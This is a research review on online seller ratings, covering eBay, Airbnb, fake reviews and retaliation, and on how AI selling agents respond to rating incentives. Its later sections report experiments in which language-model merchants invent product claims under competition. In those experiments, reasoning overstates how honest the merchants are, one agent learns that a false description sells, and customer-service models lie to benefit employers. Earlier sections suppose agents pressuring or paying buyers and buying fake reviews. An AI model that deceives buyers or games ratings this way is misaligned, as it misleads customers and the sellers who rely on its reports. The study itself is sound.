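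| Measure of a bad sale | Selection's share, with conduct at its old level | Selection's share, with conduct at its new level |
|---|---|---|
| Low star ratings | 77% | 75% |
| Negative or neutral ratings | 49% | 60% |
| Complaints | 60% | 70% |

Hui and colleagues object that the earlier study, by Klein and colleagues, picked its sellers about a year before the change. Those still trading when the rule changed had already lasted that long, and such experienced sellers seldom quit. They also argue that exit is too narrow a test, since a failing professional may still come back to sell an old phone. In their own data, before the change, each low star rating predicted about 5 fewer sales over the next six months. After the change, it predicted about 11 fewer. When they applied their method to Klein and colleagues' data, selection still explained 48% to 58% of the improvement.

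Their method also has a weakness, because it counts any movement of trade away from weak sellers in those months as an effect of the rule, including movement that would have happened anyway. They tried to correct for this by projecting each seller's earlier trend forward, and selection's share stayed above 60%. But they had no comparable marketplace without the rule change to check the projection against.

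The two findings can be reconciled. Klein and colleagues compared sellers with themselves, so the better conduct they found doesn't depend on whether other sellers left. The larger dataset casts doubt on their other claim, that little else happened. Better conduct probably explains between a quarter and a half of the gain, with the rest coming from buyers moving away from weak sellers.

### Badges and refunds

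Platforms also reward good sellers with badges and protect buyers with refunds. In *Reputation and Regulations* (2016), Hui, Saeedi, Shen and Sundaresan studied what happened when eBay added buyer protection to a market that already had badges. Buyers then paid a smaller premium to sellers with badges, presumably because a buyer who can get a refund has less need of a trustworthy seller. But sellers improved their service, more of the low-quality ones left, and the researchers estimate that total welfare, the combined gains of everyone in the market, rose by 2.9%.

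So a smaller reward for reputation coincided with better conduct, which makes sense if refunds deter some of the same misconduct that ratings do. A seller who hides a worn battery for an extra $20, then has to take the laptop back and return $400, loses the gain within days, which matters even to a seller who cares little about next month's sales. A refund claim is also easier than a rating for an AI agent's owner to act on, since it concerns one sale and usually comes with a reason.

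Refunds may also do harm, however. In *More Trusting, Less Trust?*, Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) model early Chinese e-commerce and find that buyer protection can reduce trust. Buyers who feel safe have less reason to avoid doubtful sellers, and trade shifts towards good sellers only when buyers are choosy.

A badge's value also depends on the competition. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2014) found in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* that eBay UK's badge raised demand more in categories where few other sellers had one. That is a change in what buyers do, but the prospect of losing a badge can change what sellers do too. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2018) found in *Certification, Reputation and Entry* that when eBay made its badge harder to get, some existing sellers improved their service to keep it, and more new sellers entered the categories where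 it had become harder to earn.

The clearest sign of sellers calculating comes from eBay's 2016 redesign of its Top Rated Seller badge, which Hui, Jin and Liu analysed in *Designing Quality Certificates*. eBay stopped basing the badge mainly on buyers' opinions and started using records of late shipping and unresolved claims. *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (Sifat and Alam, 2026), which summarises the work, explains that sellers improved on the new measures, especially those near the cutoff, and made just enough effort to stay above it. Fewer than 1% of buyers ever looked at the detailed ratings on sellers' profile pages, so the badge was the part of a seller's record that most buyers saw.

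### Which motives survive delegation

Field data record what sellers did but give little evidence of why. A seller whose scores rose in 2008 may have wanted to protect future sales, felt stung by public criticism, or feared losing the account. Resnick and colleagues thought that esteem in the community was an unlikely reward on eBay, but they allowed that self-esteem or personal ethics might keep people honest where financial incentives would not.

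Sellers who stay just above a badge cutoff are probably responding to income, since pride in good service would give them no reason to stop there. The larger gains among weak sellers in 2008 fit a fear of exclusion, but those sellers also had more room to improve on a five-star scale, which could explain much of the difference. Sellers who make less effort after their first negative rating may be responding to the loss of future income or to disappointment at losing a perfect record.

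Income is the motive most likely to survive when an agent does the selling, because the account's owner still gains and loses money. It even has some advantages with software, since a seller can put the cutoff for late shipments straight into the agent's instructions and the agent can check it every day. But the agent may then neglect whatever the badge leaves out, as people do. For example, it may describe a battery inaccurately, which is harder to count than a late parcel.

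Pride is harder to replace. It restrains people exactly when the honesty condition fails, such as when few buyers will notice a lie. When a conscientious seller lets an agent write the listings, the seller's pride no longer restrains what each sentence says, and only the agent's training or instructions can take its place.

The list of complaints from before 2008 shows roughly which jobs delegation to an agent affects. Sellers usually still do the packing and posting, so the evidence that ratings improve those jobs should still hold. The agent takes over communication and can answer every message within seconds, whether or not ratings give it a reason to. That could eliminate many of the complaints about communication, which made up 43% of the total. The seller's rating might then rise after delegation even if the agent's descriptions were less accurate than the seller's own.

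Trade can shift towards better sellers without the agent having any motive, and Hui and colleagues estimate that this shift produced at least half of the improvement in 2008. But the shift helps only if some sellers are worse than others, as in the example with two sellers. If both use the same agent and 7% of each one's sales go wrong, 7% of all sales will go wrong whichever seller buyers choose.

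When many accounts share a fault because they use the same agent, a platform could deal with it by banning the agent. Suspending one seller's account removes only one of the agent's users, while banning the agent from every account would take customers away from its developer. eBay has already begun to block some outside agents. Such a ban would discipline developers as ratings discipline sellers only if it depended on how the agent's sales turned out, and a platform can work that out only if it records which agent handled each sale.

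## Field evidence on inflated, retaliatory and fake ratings

Ratings changed how eBay sellers behaved even though they poorly reflected what buyers thought. Buyers give high marks to work they would never pay for again, keep quiet after a bad trade, or soften a complaint because the seller might respond, and some sellers buy their reviews. Most of this makes cheating less likely to lead to a bad rating. Fake reviews also make a bad rating easier to repair. All of this happened without AI selling agents. They could make most of these problems worse, but they could also be easier than people to keep from retaliating.

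### Rating inflation

Average ratings can rise because sellers get better or because buyers become more lenient. Economists call the increase from leniency "rating inflation", and the scores alone can't show how large it is. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) measured it on a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry. The average rating there rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%.

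To find out how much of this was leniency, the researchers compared the public ratings with private scores, which the platform had also asked the same employers for over some months and which freelancers would never see. Private scores fell between June 2014 and early 2015, while public scores for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% publicly gave about four stars or more. Employers who were happy in private almost never gave bad public ratings.

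Written comments covered a much longer period. Filippas and colleagues trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the words, then used it to rate later comments by the early standard. Actual ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86 over the decade to 2016, but the ratings predicted from the comments rose only to 4.25. The other 0.61 stars, about 68% of the increase, were inflation. A cruder check also showed inflation, as employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If the comments also became kinder, the 68% is too low.

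Freelancers on this platform could not answer a bad rating with one of their own, because neither side saw its rating before submitting one. Filippas and colleagues think that many employers simply didn't want to hurt the person they were rating. In their model, an employer gets some satisfaction b from telling the truth. A bad rating costs the freelancer Δw in later pay, and the employer feels a fraction c of that loss. After a bad job, the employer gives a good rating anyway if

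b ≤ c · Δw

Suppose a job is worth $100 if it succeeds, and half the freelancers succeed 90% of the time and the rest 50%. If all employers rate truthfully, a freelancer whose last rating was good can earn about $76 and one whose last rating was bad about $57, so a bad rating costs the freelancer about $19. An employer who feels a third of the freelancer's loss, about $6.30, will give a failed job a good rating if honesty is worth only $5 to them.

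With only two possible ratings, this leniency partly limits itself. Once employers rate only one failure in five honestly, a good rating means less and is worth about $71, so the cost of a bad one drops to $14. The same employer now feels a loss of $4.70 and rates honestly. Scores can climb further on a five-star scale because the meaning of each score can change. When nearly everyone has five stars, four stars marks a freelancer as one of the worst, so an employer who would once have given four now gives five.

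A rule change in March 2015 helped to show whether employers inflated ratings out of kindness or out of fear of angry freelancers. The platform began publishing the private scores as averages, updated only after five new ratings so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which. Employers who feared only an angry freelancer therefore had no reason to change their scores. Yet private scores started rising at once, while the tone of the comments hardly changed.

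Platforms may not mind inflated ratings. *What's in an Airbnb Five-Star Rating?* (Decker, 2022) reports that over 71% of Airbnb listings in the United States displayed five stars in 2019. Decker's model suggests that giving every adequate listing the top rating makes customers willing to consider more listings, which raises Airbnb's profits.

Someone buying a used laptop probably feels less sympathy for the seller than an employer feels for a freelancer after weeks of messages. If the buyer knows that software handled the sale, that sympathy may shrink further, and ratings might become more candid. But an AI selling agent could also make ratings less candid. Human sellers already ask for good ratings when they remember to. An agent could remind every buyer that a small family business depends on five-star ratings, and test different wordings on thousands of buyers. In the model, these appeals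 raise c. Both effects are inferences from how people treat human sellers, and they might roughly cancel out.

### Retaliation

Before its 2008 rule change, eBay published each rating immediately, so whoever rated second could respond in kind. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left a negative, neutral or later withdrawn rating, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who answered a negative rating with another negative did so after a median of about 18 hours, compared with about three days for replies to a positive rating.

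Some of these sellers were no doubt just angry, but retaliation also helped their business. Later buyers could see in a seller's history that he punished critics, and a buyer who had received a negative rating had a reason to agree that both sides would withdraw theirs. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay trades, but in one of their own American samples, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were not positive.

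Reciprocal rating also had a benefit, because a seller who left a positive rating first often got one back, which put a satisfactory trade on record. Any remedy for retaliation therefore risked leaving the site with fewer ratings. Bolton and colleagues compared two remedies. A site could hide both ratings until both were in, as Airbnb does now, or give buyers an extra rating that sellers couldn't trace to them. eBay chose the extra rating in 2007 and introduced it as detailed star ratings.

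RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, had already switched to hidden ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings of each other fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but programmers received fewer ratings and their average score didn't change significantly. MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, also hid ratings, and 18.7% of its buyers' ratings were negative, neutral or withdrawn. Those buyers seem to have been unusually candid, though Brazilian payment and postal services could explain some of the gap.

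*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) describes an experiment Airbnb ran in May and June 2014. One group's reviews appeared immediately, while the other group's stayed hidden for up to two weeks. Guests gave five stars 74% of the time when reviews appeared immediately and 73% of the time when they were hidden at first. Hiding reviews also raised the share of guest reviews with negative text from 13% to 14%.

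Holtz and Fradkin (2020) add in *Tit for Tat?* that guests' one-star ratings fell by 31%, because guests could no longer take revenge on hosts who had criticised them. So hiding the reviews encouraged some mild criticism and prevented some spiteful criticism. People also reviewed more often, apparently out of curiosity about what the other side had written. Mantica reports in *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* that the second review arrived 35% sooner after the first.

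| Site and remedy | Effect on ratings | Effect on the market |
|---|---|---|
| RentACoder hides ratings, 2005 | Correlation between the two sides falls from 0.62 to 0.21; no significant change in the average | Not measured |
| Airbnb hides reviews, 2014 | Guests' average rating falls by 0.25% | No fall in demand for weaker hosts |
| eBay stops sellers leaving negative ratings, 2008 | More negative ratings at first, then a recovery | Better conduct, and trade moves to better sellers |

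The Airbnb result suggests that fear of getting a bad review is not the main cause of inflated ratings. With that fear gone, 73% of guests' ratings were still perfect, which is consistent with the reluctance to do harm that Filippas and colleagues found. Fradkin and colleagues also found no sign that the more candid reviews helped guests avoid poor hosts, perhaps because the ratings changed so little. The eBay change had a larger effect, but it also permanently stopped sellers from retaliating with negative ratings.

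An eBay seller who wants revenge on a buyer today has to take it through messages or in court. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) mentions news reports of a seller who phoned a buyer with threats after a negative rating and of a seller who sued a buyer. Retaliating this way takes time and anger, but an AI selling agent could write to every critic within seconds, dispute each point and write again the next day. Even if each message were polite, complaining would become more tiresome and some buyers would stop, though this is conjecture. The reply tools that eBay and Facebook offer are too limited for this, so the problem is more likely to come from a general-purpose agent that is allowed to send any message.

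But software is also much easier than a person to keep from retaliating. A developer can stop the agent from contacting a buyer once a rating is in, or limit it to one reply offering a return. The restriction would apply to every seller who uses the agent, though sellers could still threaten buyers themselves. Without it, an agent trained to maximise ratings might learn that pressuring buyers raises them. Buyers would also have to know about the restriction. Retaliation silences people mostly because they expect it, so a buyer who thinks the agent might retaliate will be just as careful as before.

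### Missing feedback

Among the eBay sellers Nosko and Tadelis studied, the median had 100% positive feedback, and a seller with 98.21% was only at the tenth percentile. Of more than 44 million American transactions in October 2011, only 0.39% received negative feedback, but buyers opened a formal dispute over more than 1%, even though a dispute takes much more effort. This suggests that some unhappy buyers left no rating, and that the high scores weren't only the result of eBay removing bad sellers quickly.

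About 35% of buyers left no feedback. Nosko and Tadelis guessed that silence often meant disappointment, so they calculated each seller's "effective percent positive" by dividing positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including those without feedback. Two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative both show 99% on eBay. If one made 120 sales and the other 150, their effective scores are 82.5% and 66%.

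The median seller scored 67% on this measure, and scores varied widely. Sellers with higher effective scores had fewer disputes, negative ratings and low star ratings, even after the researchers accounted for the scores that buyers could see. eBay didn't publish sellers' total transactions, so buyers couldn't calculate the effective score and use it to choose sellers. This made the score a fairly good way to study what happened to people who bought from a worse seller by chance.

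Nosko and Tadelis followed 935,326 people who joined eBay in 2011. Those who bought from a seller in the top quarter were about 4 percentage points more likely to buy on eBay again within 180 days than those who bought from one in the bottom quarter, but only about 2 points more likely to go back to the same seller. Disappointed buyers were drawing conclusions about eBay as a whole, especially if they were new. At a buyer's third purchase, choosing a seller with an effective score 10 points higher raised the chance that the buyer would return to eBay by about 3.3 points. After a thousand purchases, the increase was about 0.2 points.

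The researchers then tested whether eBay could use the score without showing it to anyone. For nearly three weeks from 14 December 2011, eBay moved sellers with high effective scores up the search results for 10% of its American traffic. Buyers in this group purchased as often as other buyers, but from slightly better sellers. Within 180 days, 61.85% had bought again, compared with 61.55% of the others. The gain falls to about 0.1 percentage points after adjusting for how much each group had bought before. That is small, but so was the change in the rankings, which raised the average effective score of the sellers people bought from by only 0.7 points.

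A single seller therefore has too little reason to treat newcomers well. If a false claim about a battery drives someone off eBay, every other seller loses that person's future business, but the dishonest seller bears none of their loss. The problem could get worse if many sellers used the same AI agent, because a buyer who caught it lying once might reasonably distrust all of their listings.

An agent could also make silence harder to interpret. Nosko and Tadelis advised eBay against publishing the effective score, because sellers would pester silent buyers to improve it. Pestering takes an agent almost no effort. Suppose it persuades 30 of the 50 silent customers in the example to leave a positive rating. The weaker seller's effective score rises from 66% to 86%, above the better seller's 82.5%, even though its sales went no better.

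An agent might also pay unhappy buyers to stay silent. If a seller gains $20 by hiding a worn battery, the agent could offer $15 to anyone who complains, on condition that they leave no feedback. The seller would still gain $5 on each buyer who complains. The buyer may be content too, but the next customer loses, because they see a perfect record. Each silent sale would lower the effective score, so that score would reflect some of this, but the displayed percentage would reflect none of it. Human sellers can make the same offer, but an agent could make it to every complainer and learn the smallest sum that each kind of buyer accepts. This is also inference, and a developer could forbid such offers as easily as threats.

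Paying people to write reviews may not help later buyers, even if it produces more reviews. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) analyses an experiment in which Airbnb offered some guests a $25 coupon to review places that had no reviews yet. The coupon raised the number of reviews by more than half, and the extra reviews were less positive. But Fradkin explains in a blog post with the same title that the places didn't get more bookings and that later guests ended up slightly worse matched. The reviews written for a coupon seem to have been less closely related to quality than unprompted ones. An agent's reminders to leave reviews could have the same result, particularly if it sent them only to buyers who seemed pleased.

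### Fake reviews

*Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026), a survey of the research, reports estimates that between 5% and 33% of online reviews are fake, depending on the site and the detection method. A buyer can't infer much about any one site from such a wide range.

Fake reviews bias a product's average rating, and collecting more reviews doesn't remove the bias if the share of fakes stays the same. When honest buyers differ only in how harsh or generous they are, their errors cancel out as ratings accumulate, but fakes all push the average in the direction the seller paid for. Suppose a product deserves 3.5 stars and has 100 honest reviews and 25 fake five-star ones. Its average is 3.8, and it would still be 3.8 with 1,000 honest reviews and 250 fakes.

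*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied how sellers buy reviews on Amazon. Sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and then got the money back from the seller, so Amazon recorded a real purchase. Ratings and sales rose while sellers were buying reviews. When they stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for newer products, as customers whom the fake reviews had persuaded to buy posted honest ones. This suggests that the sellers were mostly promoting poor products rather than helping good ones get started.

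Fake reviews weaken the incentive to be honest because they let a seller undo a bad rating. The number needed rises with the product's average rating. A product with an average of 4.0 needs three five-star reviews to cancel a one-star review, while a product with an average of 4.8 needs nineteen. If each fake costs the seller $10, that comes to $30 in the first case and $190 in the second. Inflated ratings therefore make a bad review more expensive to cancel, unless fakes become nearly free.

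Generative AI has made fake reviews nearly free to write. Sterner argues that it lowers the cost of faking reviews by more than it lowers the cost of detecting them, so fakes will become more common unless detection keeps up. The argument is based on costs and does not measure how many reviews are machine-written. It applies best to sites that let anyone post. On sites such as eBay, where a reviewer must first complete a purchase, writing the review was never the main expense. The Amazon scheme required a real account, a real order, a refund and a willing participant, and a language model supplies none of these.

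An AI selling agent with access to the seller's messages and money could also recruit reviewers, track their orders and send the refunds. This tedious work now limits how many reviews a small seller can buy. A dishonest seller might ask an agent to do it. An agent told only to raise the rating might do it without being asked, which would be more alarming, though this is speculation. Platforms can respond with stricter checks, but Sterner notes that demanding more proof from reviewers puts honest ones off, and that filters built to catch fakes can also remove unusual but genuine reviews.

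In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake reviews, including AI-written ones, and bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. It also bars businesses from using intimidation or groundless legal threats to suppress criticism. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also bans fake reviews and requires firms that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The Facebook scheme breaks the American rule, whether a person or an agent arranges it. It is less clear whether the rule covers a refund in exchange for silence, because the buyer is paid not to write a review.

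## Experiment: does a falling rating make an AI merchant stop inventing claims

The field evidence comes from human sellers, who notice when their ratings fall and usually care. To test whether AI agents react the same way, researchers need a market where some agents are penalized for lying and others are not. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a market, in which AI merchants rewrite product listings over several rounds and their ratings fall when buyers complain. The falling rating alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They became much more honest when software also alerted them to the fall and told them to undo their latest change.

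### A market that rewards invented claims

Yang and colleagues took their goods from real catalogues covering 3,350 brands and 793,678 products. Each merchant was a language model that wrote listings for one brand and competed with brands selling similar products. The researchers showed it some of a product's recorded attributes, such as materials, certifications and key features, and withheld the rest. The merchant could leave the gaps unfilled or add claims of its own.

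An added claim counted as fabrication if the full catalogue record didn't support it. The researchers checked this only after each round, and the platform in the simulation never saw the full record. Catalogues sometimes omit real features, so a few of these claims may have been true by luck, but the merchant had no grounds for making them.

The merchants ran on two open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and two closed models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The merchants rarely invented claims when their product differed from its rivals. When many merchants sold nearly the same thing, their honest listings looked alike, so a merchant could stand out only by adding claims.

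Under competition, models told to list only genuine attributes still fabricated in a majority of listings. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the honesty instruction, including a polite request, a strict ban and a checklist. When the prompt also told merchants to beat their competitors, between 43% and 93% of the added claims were false, depending on the model and wording, compared with 82% to 99% when the prompt didn't mention honesty. Only a warning that false claims lead to complaints and a lower rating helped much. It cut fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemma stayed at 81% and Llama at 72%.

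However, these prompts contradicted their own request for honesty. One told the merchant that its "ONLY objective" was to beat competitors on attractiveness, and another told it to "Ignore generic disclaimers." A merchant that ignored the request for honesty was arguably following a different instruction. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a merchant would behave if the seller only asked for an accurate listing.

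### A penalty based only on complaints

A real platform can't check every claim, so the simulated one saw only how many buyers complained. The complaint rate D is

D = p₁H + p₀(1 − H) + random variation

H is the share of buyers whom the listing misled. It depends on how much the merchant fabricated and how many buyers it reached, a number that grows with its rating. p₁ is the chance that a misled buyer complains, and p₀ is the chance that a satisfied buyer complains anyway, for instance because a parcel came late.

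The merchant's rating r runs from 0 to 1, and the merchant sees it as zero to five stars. Each round the rating recovers a little by itself and falls by a penalty P:

P = c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ)

Here c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The allowance τ (tau) is a complaint rate slightly above what an honest merchant normally gets, and rates below it carry no penalty. λ (lambda), which Yang and colleagues set at about 3.6, makes the penalty harsher for merchants with higher ratings.

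Suppose a merchant with four stars (r = 0.8) misleads 40% of its buyers. If 30% of misled buyers complain and 5% of satisfied ones do, the complaint rate is 0.12 + 0.03, or 15%, which is 8 percentage points above the 7% allowance. The multiplier is 1 + 3.6 × 0.8 = 3.88, so with c = 1 the penalty is about 0.31. If natural recovery adds 0.02, the rating drops to 0.51, or about two and a half stars, in one round.

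An honest merchant with the same rating has a complaint rate of 5%, which is below the allowance, so it loses nothing. Without the allowance, it would lose 0.19 for complaints it did nothing to deserve, and its rating would fall to about 0.63.

The penalty rises with the rating because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers trust highly rated merchants and are slower to complain about them. By their calculation, a flat penalty would deter a merchant at the bottom of the scale 4.6 times as much as one at the top. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar assumption in a simulation of customer service. The simulated customers caught about 72% of an agent's lies when they started with low trust and 32% when they started with high trust, but the researchers had designed trusting customers to check less.

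The eBay records loosely fit the assumption, since sellers received further negative ratings faster after their first one. Worse service could also explain that. If buyers instead expect more of a five-star seller and complain sooner, the rule would punish the best sellers too harshly.

The allowance protected honest merchants in the simulation. They kept 100% of their sales under the new rule, but only 89% when the researchers removed the allowance. They kept 91% under a flat penalty and 96% under the standard Beta rule, because every undeserved complaint lowers the Beta score a little. That score is usually the number of satisfied buyers plus one, divided by the total number of buyers plus two.

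Yang and colleagues calculate that the allowance would also let a perfectly rational merchant mislead about 2.3% of buyers without any penalty, or 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complained. When they told the language models to lie just below the allowance, the models fabricated far too much, lost their ratings and still misled 24% to 35% of buyers, more than the perfectly rational merchant would have.

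The allowance would be hard for a platform to set because it depends on how often satisfied buyers complain, and complaints aren't labelled as deserved or undeserved. An audit of a few hundred sales could give an estimate. The rule fails if misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones, which is a real risk on sites where many unhappy buyers stay silent.

### Separating the penalty from the reminder

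A merchant that becomes more honest after a penalty may be reacting to the penalty or to a prompt that made it stop and think. Yang and colleagues ran each merchant in four versions to tell these apart.

| Version | Can complaints lower the rating? | Extra note | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | None | High |
| B | No | General advice to review its work | Within 0.04 of A |
| C | Yes | The same general advice | About the same as B |
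| D | Yes | A note that its score and sales fell after its last change | 0.17 to 0.62 lower than B |

Versions B and C received their general advice in the same rounds that version D received its note, and the texts were about the same length. The advice never mentioned ratings, sales or honesty.

The rating incentive barely changed the merchants' behavior in the comparison between B and C, which is the most direct test of its effect. Merchants in version C saw their stars every round and could write notes to themselves for later rounds. Their instructions said that sales depended on reputation, but they kept fabricating claims. The instructions didn't say that false claims lowered the rating, and the merchants didn't work this out themselves.

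In version D, code checked whether the rating had fallen and, if so, added the note. It told the merchant that "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you" and that it should reverse that change. When the note disappeared after one round, merchants became honest, recovered their rating and started fabricating again. Yang and colleagues therefore kept a version of the note in place for the rest of the run. With this memory, the share of added claims that were false fell by 57 percentage points for Gemma and 62 for Llama, the two heaviest fabricators, and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed models. Gemma settled at 16% and Llama at 20%.

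Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants restrained themselves out of self-interest, but the experiment doesn't establish this because it didn't include merchants who got the note without a fall in their rating. A model told that its last change was hurting sales might reverse the change even if this were false. The note also identified the cause and prescribed the remedy, which left the merchant little to work out. The results show that a penalty plus an explanation works, but they don't show whether the penalty has to be real.

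The explanation was also more reliable than it would be on a real site. In the simulation, a rating fell only when complaints exceeded the allowance, usually because of a false claim. On a real site, an agent might add "battery lasts fifty minutes" to a laptop listing in the same week that a courier crushes several of the seller's boxes. The rating would fall, and an agent following the note's instruction to reverse its last change would delete the honest sentence. Quoting the buyers' complaints in the note would avoid this mistake.

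### Stating a penalty and experiencing one

Yang and colleagues also tested stating the rule in the prompt. In every round, merchants were told that claims they couldn't back up would lead to complaints, a lower rating and far fewer buyers. The researchers then had a second model read the reasons merchants gave for their changes.

Under the penalty, merchants blamed a fall in rating or sales on their own false claim and proposed removing it in 27% to 69% of those reasons, but about half of the added claims were still false. When a real fall triggered the note, they did this in 62% to 80% of the reasons, and fabrication dropped to between 0.06 and 0.31. Stating the rule therefore changed the merchants' reasoning more than their conduct, and their explanations made them seem more honest than they were.

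*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) notes that people also choose differently when they are told the odds than when they learn them from experience. But the merchants' experience also reached them as text. The triggered note differed from the stated rule in its timing, its reference to the merchant's own last change and its direct order. Any of these differences could explain the result.

When Yang and colleagues rewrote the triggered note to spell out the honesty rule, merchants became honest even where lying carried no penalty. The researchers rejected that version because it spoiled their test of incentives, but a seller who just wants accurate listings would presumably prefer it. Since the other honesty instructions had only a weak effect, this result suggests that small differences in prompts strongly affect these models.

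Two experiments outside retail had similar results. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which four players contribute to a common pot and can pay to punish one another. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered AI agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the model's size. As in version C, the agents didn't adjust to the penalty the way people do.

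*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of AI firms that tended to divide a market between them instead of competing. A written ban on collusion had no reliable effect. A system that detected collusion, imposed fines and sent each firm a notice every round cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The notices explained the firm's status, the penalties and how to recover, so this experiment also combines a real penalty with an explanation. It used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of which are newer than the models in Yang and colleagues' study.

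### Protecting buyers from an agent that never learns

A penalty can help buyers even if the agent learns nothing from it, because a merchant with a poor rating sells less. If a falling rating cuts a dishonest merchant's sales from 100 a round to 30, the merchant misleads 70% fewer buyers even if its listing stays the same.

Yang and colleagues found that their rule gave buyers the best results of the rules they compared. But every merchant in that comparison had the reflection note, so the gains came from both fewer sales by low-rated merchants and more honest listings. The comparison doesn't show how well the rule would work with ordinary agents without the note.

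A different simulation comes closer to testing the effect of lower sales alone. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve AI buyers and twelve seller accounts. One operator ran some of the seller accounts and was instructed to always describe poor cars as better ones. These accounts never became more honest. When an account's rating fell below 0.3, the operator replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8, so it could escape a bad record without penalty.

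Even so, with ratings visible, the dishonest accounts took less than 5% of revenue when they made up three of the twelve sellers, and 10% to 17% when they made up nine. The buyers, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, mostly avoided them. Ratings may not fully explain this, because buyers could also compare prices with descriptions and remember their own past purchases. Karten and colleagues found that the buyers didn't use the gap in ratings systematically. The buyers' caution also meant fewer bids, which fell from about ten per round with three dishonest accounts to six with nine.

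So a rating system can work on an AI seller much as it does on a careless human seller, by sending buyers elsewhere, but it doesn't help people who bought before the rating fell.

### Who would install the note

The reflection note is part of the merchant's software. A platform can lower a rating, but it can't normally edit the instructions of a seller's agent.

Sellers have some reason to add the note themselves. It appears only when the rating has fallen, concerns sales rather than morals, and costs almost nothing. A seller who would never write "be honest" in the instructions might still write "undo whatever made our rating drop". But lies that buyers never notice, such as an invented repair, wouldn't trigger the note.

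Developers could include the note in every copy of a selling agent, so that even sellers who never think about it would have it. But a developer competing for sellers may hesitate if rival agents win more sales by inventing claims.

The platform could also influence the agent through the messages it already sends sellers about their ratings. The notices in *Institutional AI* came from the market's enforcement system rather than the firms' owners. A marketplace could likewise tell an agent which claim buyers had complained about, and compare the old and new listings to see what had changed. This would be easiest where the platform also makes the agent, as Meta and eBay do. An outside agent might disregard the message, since developers try to make agents wary of instructions in text from others.

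### What newer models do

The four models in Yang and colleagues' experiment are old by the standards of late 2026. Each run lasted only five or six rounds, so "stable" honesty means honesty over that short span. Complaints followed a formula and arrived before the next listing, whereas real complaints can take weeks.

The researchers checked whether the false claims would mislead other language models. Given two listings for the same product, AI buyers chose the one with invented features at least 80% of the time. But the buyers saw only attributes and prices, with no ratings or reviews, so they had little reason to doubt the invented features.

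*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer sellers in a market without ratings. The products were real data tools that look up information on Amazon or Instagram, and AI buyers chose among them by reading short descriptions. Each seller saw a real example of what its tool returned, and its only instruction was to get chosen more often. The researchers then counted the types of information that a seller's description promised but the example didn't contain.

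On Amazon, descriptions written by human vendors contained about 0.5 unsupported claims each. After nineteen rounds of rewriting, descriptions by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had at most 0.8, while those by Gemini 3.8 Flash had 4.7. In the Gemini markets, buyers' success rate in finding a tool that could answer their question fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the rate for choosing at random.

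In a shorter test, adding one sentence that asked sellers to describe only what their tool returned cut Gemini's unsupported claims from 3.9 to 0.8 per description. Yang and colleagues got much weaker results from honesty instructions, perhaps because nothing else in the prompt for this test told the seller to win at any cost. Tang and colleagues point out that vendors write these instructions and may leave such a sentence out.

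Their market also shows that an agent can learn to lie from its sales when buyers have no way to complain. One Gemini seller ran a database of seller contacts that couldn't answer any of the buyers' questions. Nobody chose it until the seller described it as a product search tool, and then it won up to 53 of 360 choices in a round. The seller went back to an accurate description twice, and both times sales stopped until it returned to the false one. The reflection note relies on trial and error to encourage honesty, but here trial and error encouraged lying. Training on market feedback can have the same effect. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) gives the example of a model that learned from audience feedback and then advertised a case as silicone, a detail it had made up.

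Newer models aren't always more honest, either. Liu and colleagues tested eighteen models as customer-service agents whose employers would profit if customers didn't get what they were owed. They scored only cases in which the model had already shown it knew the right answer, so ignorance can't explain the false statements. Without being told to lie, GPT-5.5 never lied and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models in Yang and colleagues' study, lied in 9% to 16% of cases, but the later Gemini 3.5 Flash lied in 36% to 39%. DeepSeek V4 Pro lied in more than half.

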